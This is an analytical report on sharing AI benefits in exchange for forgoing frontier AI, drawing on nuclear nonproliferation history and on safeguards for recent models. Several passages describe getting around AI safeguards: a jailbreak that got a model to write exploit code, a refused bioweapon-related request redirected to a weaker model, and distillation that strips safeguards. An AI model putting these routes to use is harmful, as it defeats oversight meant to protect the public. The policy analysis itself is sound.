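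At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.025 percent of its holdings. Its giving has since increased. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, it approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million of that.

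The binding part of this arrangement is that a charity owns the shares and must use them for charitable purposes. Its board decides how fast the money is spent and where it goes. In 2025 the foundation also promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI risks, but set no public deadline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, a promise without legal force to give away most of one's wealth.

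Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, but Dennis and colleagues point out that this does not oblige it to distribute profits above any level. Its founders and employees have made larger commitments personally. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company would match the employees' donations. Founders who have only announced a pledge can still change course, unlike donors who have already transferred shares to a charity.

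None of these published commitments appears to reserve a fixed share for other countries, and none rewards a state for forgoing frontier AI. Some of the money will surely help people abroad, for example if it pays for a new medicine, but that help would be aid because it wouldn't depend on their governments signing an agreement.

### Could the whole world own shares?

Dennis and colleagues suggest that a group of governments could buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. Altman proposed a national version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large American companies would pay a tax of 2.5 percent of their value, in shares, into a fund that would pay every adult citizen. Extending such a fund worldwide would mean asking American voters to share it with about 24 times as many people.

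The OpenAI Foundation's entire holding, divided among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, would give each person a single payment of about $20. If the foundation paid out 4 percent a year, it would distribute $6.7 billion annually, or less than $10 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. A fund would need to own a substantial part of the whole industry to add much to a national budget. If it owned a tenth of companies worth a combined $20 trillion and paid out at the same rate, it would distribute $80 billion a year.

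One large advantage of shares in a nonproliferation bargain is that their value rises with the industry the state has given up, so its compensation grows as the frontier advances. The state would also own the shares from the start, which partly answers Stafford and Trager's concern that the leader may lose interest in compensating it. But the companies' home government could still freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

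Ownership would also give forgoing states a reason to oppose safety rules that slow the companies down, since their governments would rely partly on AI dividends. And if the agreement halted frontier development everywhere, the shares might fall sharply, reducing members' compensation when they had given up the most.

### Who would enforce a company's promise?

O'Keefe and colleagues admit that companies might escape a windfall clause through loopholes, clever accounting or plain refusal. Under their brackets, a company with profits of 2 percent of gross world product would owe about $251 billion at today's scale. If it split into two equal companies, they would owe less than $22 billion between them. A well-written clause could count related companies together, but somebody would have to check the accounts and be able to sue. A forgoing state that was not a party to the pledge might have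 no right to do either. A company may also renegotiate its promise before the large profits arrive, as OpenAI's abandoned caps show.

Others object that governments should tax the profits instead of letting private companies decide how to spend such sums. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but reply that a pledge needs the consent of only a few companies, while tax reform needs a political majority. They add that companies can send money abroad more readily than governments do. This second reply has some support, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. The clause could also excuse a company whose taxes were already high enough.

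*Democratising AI* (2023) gives another reason to spread the profits, which is that AI systems draw much of their value from centuries of human writing and other work. On that view, rich countries owe this money, so it is as unsuitable for a bargain as any other benefit they owe.

Private donations are poorly suited to a bargain in which benefits depend on restraint. A foundation might, for good humanitarian reasons, keep funding hospitals in a country that had started a forbidden training run. It might also ignore a country that had kept every promise. If a frontier government told the foundation whom to pay, the money would serve that government's foreign policy without the legislature having voted on it. Payments promised in a treaty would be more dependable if the governments that signed it raised the money themselves.

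## Did sharing civilian nuclear technology spread weapons?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, but that technology could also help them build such weapons. Civilian nuclear assistance did sometimes lead to weapons, as in India, but researchers disagree about how typical India was.

To make bomb material, a country needs either enrichment plants, which can raise uranium to weapons grade, or reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. A country can run nuclear power stations without either by buying enriched fuel abroad and burying the used fuel. The US-based Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that burial is cheaper than reprocessing.

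### Atoms for Peace

In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the UN General Assembly on December 8, 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Nuclear states would hand over weapons-grade uranium and other materials, and the agency would share them with other countries, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). The IAEA opened in 1957 but never became the large bank of nuclear material Eisenhower described. Most sharing took place under agreements between two governments.

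Congress relaxed American nuclear secrecy in 1954, and by the end of the decade the United States had agreements with about 40 countries. Most of the early agreements covered research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes but no electricity. Washington offered to pay half the cost of a reactor, up to $350,000, and to lease uranium fuel enriched to no more than 20 percent and containing up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235. American laboratories trained foreign scientists. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, governments declassified a large body of research, including the chemistry of separating plutonium from used fuel. The Soviet Union ran a similar programme for its own partners.

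Recipients promised to use this help only for peaceful purposes, and usually agreed to return used fuel and admit American inspectors. But these conditions covered only what the supplier had provided. A government could build a second plant of its own and keep inspectors out of it.

Many developing countries received much less than American officials had promised. In *The Wretched Atom* (2021), the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin describes how those officials advertised abundant energy, blooming deserts and cures for disease. Poorer countries mostly got research reactors, isotopes, and techniques such as irradiating seeds and food. Hamblin argues that Washington also used the programme to influence other countries' weapons plans and to corner the markets for uranium and thorium. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) lists Colombia, Ghana, Jamaica, Morocco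 and Peru among the countries that acquired research reactors but never went on to nuclear power.

### India's 1974 test and the suppliers' response

Canada offered India a research reactor, later named CIRUS, in 1955, and the United States sold India the heavy water that allowed the reactor to run on natural uranium. India promised both governments that it would use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but neither insisted on inspections. CIRUS started up in 1960. By the mid-1960s India had built its own reprocessing plant, using chemistry that the United States had made public.

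On May 18, 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking any promise. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept that argument, and it suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test.

Seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to accept safeguards on listed exports and to rule out any nuclear explosion. The guidelines also urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. During the 1970s the United States opposed such sales to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller reports that each time it at least partly succeeded in stopping the sale or tightening the safeguards.

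Suppliers then closed the gap that let a buyer keep some plants uninspected. From 1978 American law required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself, and the suppliers' group adopted the same rule in 1992. The United States also required the United Arab Emirates, in a 2009 agreement, and later Taiwan to give up making nuclear fuel, as Cleary describes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. Miller thinks the United States should not insist on this condition, because buyers can turn to Russia, which doesn't ask for it.

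### Fuhrmann's case that civilian help is dangerous

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a weapon, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. One explanation is that trained people and equipment make a bomb cheaper, so a government would build one in response to a smaller threat.

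In his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann added that the danger was greatest when an international crisis followed the aid. The book's cases include American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq from 1975 to 1981.

A correlation like this could appear even if the help had no effect, because governments that want a bomb have good reason to seek civilian help first. Sweden, for example, set up its civilian programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for making weapons. Suppose 10 of 100 countries want a bomb. Of these, 8 sign cooperation agreements, as do 30 of the other 90. Half of the countries that want a bomb, and no others, start a weapons programme, whether or not they receive help. Then 4 of the 38 recipients start one, compared with 1 of the 62 non-recipients. Recipients are more than six times as likely to start a programme, although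 the help changed nothing.

*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that suppliers were also selective, favouring allies, democracies and the enemies of their enemies. This selection could bias the results in either direction, because an ally under American protection may need a bomb less, while a country with a powerful enemy may need one more. Fuhrmann found very little evidence that suppliers were acting on nonproliferation norms. That is a problem for the grand-bargain account of the treaty, because if aid follows alliances, a government has little reason to think restraint will earn it more.

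### Sensitive assistance

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied a narrower category, sensitive assistance, which means helping a country design or build weapons, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it with enrichment or reprocessing plants. He counted twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000. Such help can spare a country years of trial and error. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working. Iraq, by contrast, tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 and failed with most of them.

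Kroenig analyzed data on 156 countries, allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. He estimated that, at any given time, a country that had received sensitive assistance was about eight times as likely to acquire a bomb as a similar country that had not. Among countries already trying to build a bomb, recipients were about four times as likely to acquire one. When Kroenig compared recipients only with closely matched non-recipients, they were about thirteen times as likely.

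These ratios depend on very few cases. Only three recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan, had acquired a bomb by 2000, and leaving out any two of them made the result statistically insignificant. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Kroenig's list includes Egypt, for French help with reprocessing in 1980, but he describes Egypt in his case studies as a country that suppliers turned away.

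Suppliers also gave much of this help on purpose. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig finds that states were more likely to provide sensitive assistance when it would constrain an enemy. His estimate is therefore better evidence of what deliberate help can achieve than of how often civilian programmes unintentionally help states build weapons.

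Kroenig also tested the effect of help with building research and power reactors, and got the opposite result. Countries that had received it were less likely to acquire weapons, although the difference was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. He suggests that the grand bargain may be working, with countries giving up the chance of a bomb in return for help with research and energy. But suppliers may instead have avoided countries they suspected of wanting weapons, which would produce the same pattern.

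Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice. According to Miller's review of the literature, they linked weapons programmes to aid for the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel. The finding does not extend to the whole programme, since much of the IAEA's aid is for other purposes, such as medicine and farming. The finding is also open to the same doubt as Fuhrmann's, because a government considering a bomb would be especially likely to ask for help with the fuel cycle.

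### Miller's case that power reactors are fairly safe

Miller looked only at nuclear energy programmes, meaning power reactors in operation or under construction. He left out research reactors because many countries have them without ever producing nuclear electricity.

| Measure | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
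| The same, counting only reactors in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of seeking weapons in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

Most of the difference in the first row disappears once Miller allows for wealth and industry. Countries with energy programmes then have 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, which could easily be chance. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. In seven of nine versions of the analysis, energy programmes were associated with lower odds, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

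Miller's data are thin too. The figure of 0.17 percent comes from a single case, Argentina, the only country with a working power reactor before it sought weapons. The success rates also depend heavily on North Korea, which briefly had power reactors under construction through the Agreed Framework. Counting these as an energy programme changes the rates to 5 of 10 with a programme and 2 of 7 without. Power reactors probably did not have a large effect, but a modest one could easily go undetected in so few cases.

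Miller and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they count different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also on Miller's list of countries that sought weapons without an energy programme. Fuhrmann can count these five as recipients of civilian help, while Miller can count them as evidence that weapons programmes don't need power stations. Both findings could be right if training and research equipment helped some governments towards a bomb and power stations did not.

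India shows how much these categories can miss. Miller counts India as having an energy programme when it sought weapons, but its plutonium came from a research reactor, and he does not measure research reactors. Kroenig leaves India off his list of recipients of sensitive assistance because he classes reactors as non-sensitive.

### Dependence as a restraint

Power reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but Miller argues that they also create political obstacles that roughly cancel this out. Reactors attract attention, as the last two rows of the table suggest, though this did not make American intelligence much more accurate. When a country had an energy programme, 48 percent of the assessments overestimated its weapons programme, compared with 15 percent when it had none. Reactors also make sanctions more damaging, because most of them need imported fuel.

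Sweden had planned to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of generating electricity. But its reactors used American heavy water, and military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors using enriched uranium and ordinary water would be cheaper. The United States would supply the fuel, subject to inspections, and kept the price low to encourage countries to choose this type of reactor. In Taiwan, most officials at a 1977 meeting favoured accepting American demands over the island's nuclear programme, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

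Miller concedes that these are easy cases, because both governments were friendly with Washington and other pressures also affected their decisions. Dependence is much less useful when the supplier has other priorities. The United States imposed nonproliferation sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them for geopolitical reasons.

Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civilian cooperation may often have held back weapons work in developing countries. Hymans's main case is Yugoslavia, where foreign contacts gave scientists more independence from their government and made it easier for them to leave. This could explain why some heavily assisted programmes achieved little, but evidence from one country cannot show how common this effect was.

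### Which kinds of sharing were dangerous?

Enrichment and reprocessing technology was the most dangerous to share because it produces fissile material, and obtaining that material is the hardest step in building a bomb. This reasoning does not depend on Kroenig's exact ratios, which deserve little trust. A research reactor like CIRUS was also dangerous without inspections. Training and published science probably helped some weapons programmes, though we cannot tell from the studies how much. Power reactors that ran on imported fuel seem to have been the safest of the valuable benefits. Suppliers could stop fuel deliveries but could not take back what scientists had learned. Similarly, an AI company can end hosted access to a model but cannot recall weights it has already shared.

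Safeguards made it harder to turn a civilian plant into a source of bomb material. Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa all made their bomb material in facilities outside IAEA safeguards. Once inspections covered all of a country's declared facilities, a government that wanted a bomb had to build secret ones or risk exposure. Roberts warns in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that inspectors cannot be relied on to react quickly enough to a diversion, and that the IAEA has conflicting duties because it also promotes nuclear power.

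Refusing to share reactors would not have stopped countries from seeking weapons in secret. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend on a foreign country supplying a large reactor.

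## Can useful AI be shared without dangerous capability?

Nuclear suppliers could sell reactors while withholding enrichment and reprocessing plants. A general-purpose AI model is much harder to divide, because the same weights that help a scientist design a vaccine can help someone design a weapon. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) calls for benefit sharing to include both technology transfer and the nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities. Those aims are compatible only if suppliers can provide some of a model's abilities and withhold others.

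### Why one model serves both purposes

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described a test in which the models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a simple virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Anthropic had not trained Claude for this task, but Claude beat sophisticated models built specifically for proteins. The result is promising for gene therapy, but the company warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

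The purpose of a request is often hard to tell from the request itself. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One had built an atlas of animal toxins, work described as a search for new painkillers and antidepressants. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said that the pathogens in these cases already circulate in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. He said nobody could determine from the cases whether a state weapons programme was involved.

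### How much do models add?

The best experimental evidence on beginners is from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

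So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further through almost every procedure. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is decent evidence against a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025, but a modest effect is still quite possible.

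Models have improved since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Governments already have trained scientists, so tests with experts matter more for a treaty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 in an exercise with the weaker Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold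 for new weapons, but doubted that this kind of test would warn of a sudden jump.

### Narrow models

A supplier could share a model that does only one job, such as a weather-forecasting model, which helps farmers but cannot write malicious software. Sharing only a model's results is safer still. Google DeepMind and its partners have published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which researchers can use without controlling any AI system.

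Limiting a model to a narrow task does not make it safe if the task is dual-use. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a drug-discovery model, when set to look for toxic compounds, had proposed 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Making a molecule is still much harder than proposing one.

General models may also be making narrow ones less attractive. In the gene-therapy test, the general model outperformed the specialised ones. If that becomes common, a state offered only narrow tools would get worse medicine as well as fewer uses for AI.

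### Hosted access with filters

With hosted access, the provider can screen each request. Fable 5 uses classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and attempts to evade the safeguards. When a classifier detects a request about certain subjects, an older model answers instead and the user is told. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, in over 1,000 hours of searching. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

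A jailbreak soon contributed to the American export order that took both models offline that month. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that when the models returned in July, a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. A small failure rate still matters if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Providers therefore also need to detect repeated attempts and close the accounts responsible.

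Filters also block legitimate work, and because dangerous requests are rare, most of the blocked requests can be harmless. Suppose that 100 of every million biology requests are malicious. A filter that catches 99 percent of these and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others would stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic initially accepted many such errors and sent most biology questions to the older model. In August it rewrote the rules and reduced these diversions by about 85 percent, but Constantin reported that it still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A country that wanted help with a vaccine for a local virus could therefore be denied the most useful part of the model.

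Determined users can also get around restrictions. In one of the five biology cases, a group tied to a military research institute asked Claude for help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible or harmful. When Claude refused, the group sent the request to a model with weaker safeguards, according to Gounder. Another scientist used Claude for weeks from a country where Anthropic does not offer it.

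Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some evidence that the strongest models' safeguards are working. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse it describes involved less capable models. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A supplier would therefore need to protect the older models it shares as well as the newest one.

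### One model in two versions

A supplier can also offer the same model with different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the latest pair, which share an underlying model and were released on November 9. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. This arrangement dates from the June launch.

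Much of the medical benefit is in the restricted version. Anthropic reported that its protein designers completed parts of the drug-design process about ten times faster with Mythos 5, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. The safeguards can also affect unrelated work. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cybersecurity classifiers interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

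Vetting works best when the supplier trusts the authorities that vouch for a user. In a nonproliferation bargain, those authorities may belong to the government whose restraint is in question. A company can confirm that a vaccine institute exists, but would struggle to learn whether it passes results to a weapons laboratory. Military ties would not prove that it does, since the American military funds infectious disease research to protect its troops.

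Monitoring would help, but it creates political problems. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to investigate attacks that span many requests. A foreign health ministry might accept that, but a defence ministry probably would not. Even a hospital might object to an American company holding sensitive records. An agreement could put the logs under joint control, but each side would then have to trust the people reading them.

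### Delayed release of weights

Once a supplier hands over a model's weights, it loses control of the filters around the model, and the recipient can retrain the model not to refuse. A supplier could reduce the danger by waiting to release the weights until defences catch up. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it limited hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview to cybersecurity defenders and companies that maintain critical software. They could start fixing flaws before Anthropic offered comparable capability to the public in June.

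Waiting is less useful in biology. A software company can distribute a repair within days, while developing vaccines and getting DNA manufacturers to screen their orders can take years. If a model can help make a known pathogen today, its advice will still work in 2030. A fixed delay of a year or two would therefore not suit every risk. Releasing weights once particular defences are in place would be better, even though recipients would not know in advance when they would receive them.

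Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the AI Security Institute found that small models trained this way resisted extensive later attempts to teach them about biological threats. But the models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. The method may make shared weights safer, but a state with its own biologists could provide much of the missing information.

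### Chips that run models but cannot train them

Training a large model requires thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. Running a finished model usually requires far fewer chips working together, and depends more on how fast each chip reads its memory. A supplier could therefore sell chips with less arithmetic power, or chips that can communicate at high speed only with a small, fixed group of others.

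Limiting buyers to weaker chips slows training, but they can compensate by using more chips or training for longer. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under American export limits. It performs about 15 percent as many operations per second as an H100 but reads its memory faster. If 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days, 100,000 H20s would need about 193 days at the same efficiency. They could match the compute behind DeepSeek-R1 in about eight days.

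Newer training methods have weakened the distinction further. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Producing the attempts is much the same work as answering customers' questions, and chips can do it without fast connections to one another. Chips supplied for everyday use can therefore do much of the work of improving a model, though they remain less suitable for the initial training of a very large one.

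More ambitious designs would build monitoring into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose giving each AI chip a guarantee processor that could verify what the chip was doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. A state would have to tamper with many chips to train a powerful model secretly. But a few altered chips could allow forbidden fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or forbidden uses, and one might be enough to copy a model's weights. Hardware controls therefore look more promising against large training runs than against misuse or theft.

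Inspectors would also have to check that factories installed the processors correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in every thousand. If a factory had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of selecting at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With 5,000 compromised devices it would be over 99 percent, though inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering. Recipients would worry about hidden controls that let the supplier disable their chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each provide a security processor, and that the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs disagreed. These measures would not cover ordinary chips already in use, which inspectors would have to track separately.

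### Distillation

Even hosted access can transfer capability. In a process called distillation, a laboratory can send a strong model many questions, collect its answers and train its own model to imitate them. This does not require the strong model's weights, and closing the laboratory's account later does not remove what its model has learned. The new model may also lack the original's safeguards.

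The answers can be cheap compared with frontier development. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $500,000, plus a smaller amount for the questions. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training an existing model with 100 billion weights on those answers would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is less than 1 percent of the 10²⁴ FLOP cap Scher and colleagues propose, so an agreement that limited only the size of training runs could fail to cover it. The laboratory would still need chips, engineers and a capable model to start from. Distillation is therefore a greater concern with a middle power that has its own AI companies than with a poor country that has none.

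The United States accuses Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale. Its fullest public account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on September 8. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly used intermediaries to get around geographic restrictions and spread their requests across several providers to avoid detection. Two days later, Anthropic made its own accusations against Chinese competitors, according to Vicens and Baptista's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (2026).

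The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, a practice known as distillation. Fable 5 had launched with a classifier meant to detect distillation. This matters for shared access because, if the agencies are right, a provider failed to stop distillation even though it was actively trying to.

The advisory accepts that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, but objects that the Chinese companies broke the American developers' terms of use to extract restricted capabilities.

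It is less clear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The advisory calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure how much it has contributed to China's AI sector.

The advisory alleges that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but these include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This discrepancy does not disprove the wider accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

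Distillation is unlikely to replace the rest of model development because it supplies relatively little training data. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers would be less than 0.1 percent of that. Such answers are far more useful per token than ordinary web text, especially for teaching reasoning and programming, so their effect could still be large. Distillation seems most likely to save a capable laboratory time and money while leaving it dependent on its own chips, data and engineers.

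The American agencies recommend looking for suspicious patterns of use, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The last measure would suit a bargain poorly, because a ministry that relied on hosted access could not be sure whether a wrong answer was accidental or deliberate. Openly switching suspected users to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, is less damaging because they know about the change.

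### What suppliers can separate now

Finished products are the easiest benefits to share safely. A country can receive a drug, a weather forecast or a protein database without being able to use the AI behind it for anything else. Hosted models also work reasonably well for teaching, translation, office work, most programming and ordinary medical questions, provided the supplier accepts some risk of distillation. For advanced biology and cybersecurity work, the supplier has to judge each institution separately, and its judgement is least reliable when it distrusts the institution's government.

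Suppliers cannot share the weights of frontier models, or large numbers of ordinary AI chips, without also sharing dangerous capability. Hardware limits might change that for chips, but only after suppliers have built them into new products and dealt with the existing stock.

This leaves suppliers with a bargaining problem, because most of what they can share safely is already on sale. A treaty could offer members a benefit they might not otherwise get by giving named hospitals and vaccine institutes the right to use a less restricted model. Inspectors could visit those institutions and review their use of the model, which would be far more practical than judging the intentions of every user in a country.

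## Can a promise of access be believed?

A state that gives up developing frontier AI in exchange for access has to trust its supplier for many years. Meanwhile, its AI engineers find other work and its ministries come to rely on foreign models. The supplier can then raise the price, add conditions or cut the state off, and the state can no longer credibly threaten to build its own models. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It can prevent agreements that would benefit both sides, because a state that foresees how weak its position will become may refuse to sign.

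Suppose access is worth 100 to a state and its own AI programme is worth 70. The state gains by joining at any price below 30. But once it has closed the programme, restarting it might be worth only 20. The supplier could then charge almost 80, leaving the state with little more than 20. A government that expects this will refuse even if the opening price is 10.

A supplier's concern for its reputation gives buyers some protection. If 20 states each pay 10 a year, raising one state's price to 80 brings in another 70 a year, but the supplier loses 190 a year if the other 19 leave in response. In a nonproliferation bargain, though, those 19 would also have closed their own programmes and might have no other supplier.

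*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. Two of the difficulties it describes also apply to promises of access. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a government that AI has made far richer, and a later government may not share the intentions of the one that signed. The paper distinguishes between penalizing a government for breaking a promise and making the promise impossible to break.

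### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

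Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a large financial stake in the dispute, but the government published no contrary evidence at the time.

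On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed blocked until the department lifted all the controls on June 30, and it returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique and had promised the US government earlier access to important new models, with staff and compute for testing them. It was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

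Foreign users lost access because of a dispute between the US government and an American company, though they had broken no promise. A contract with Anthropic would not have protected them, so a guarantee of access has to bind the supplier's government as well as the supplier. The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and users could go back to an older model. Cutting a country off from every model after five years of use would be far worse.

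### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department fairly regularly sends these letters about semiconductor exports to specific customers in China, but this one was unprecedented in breadth.

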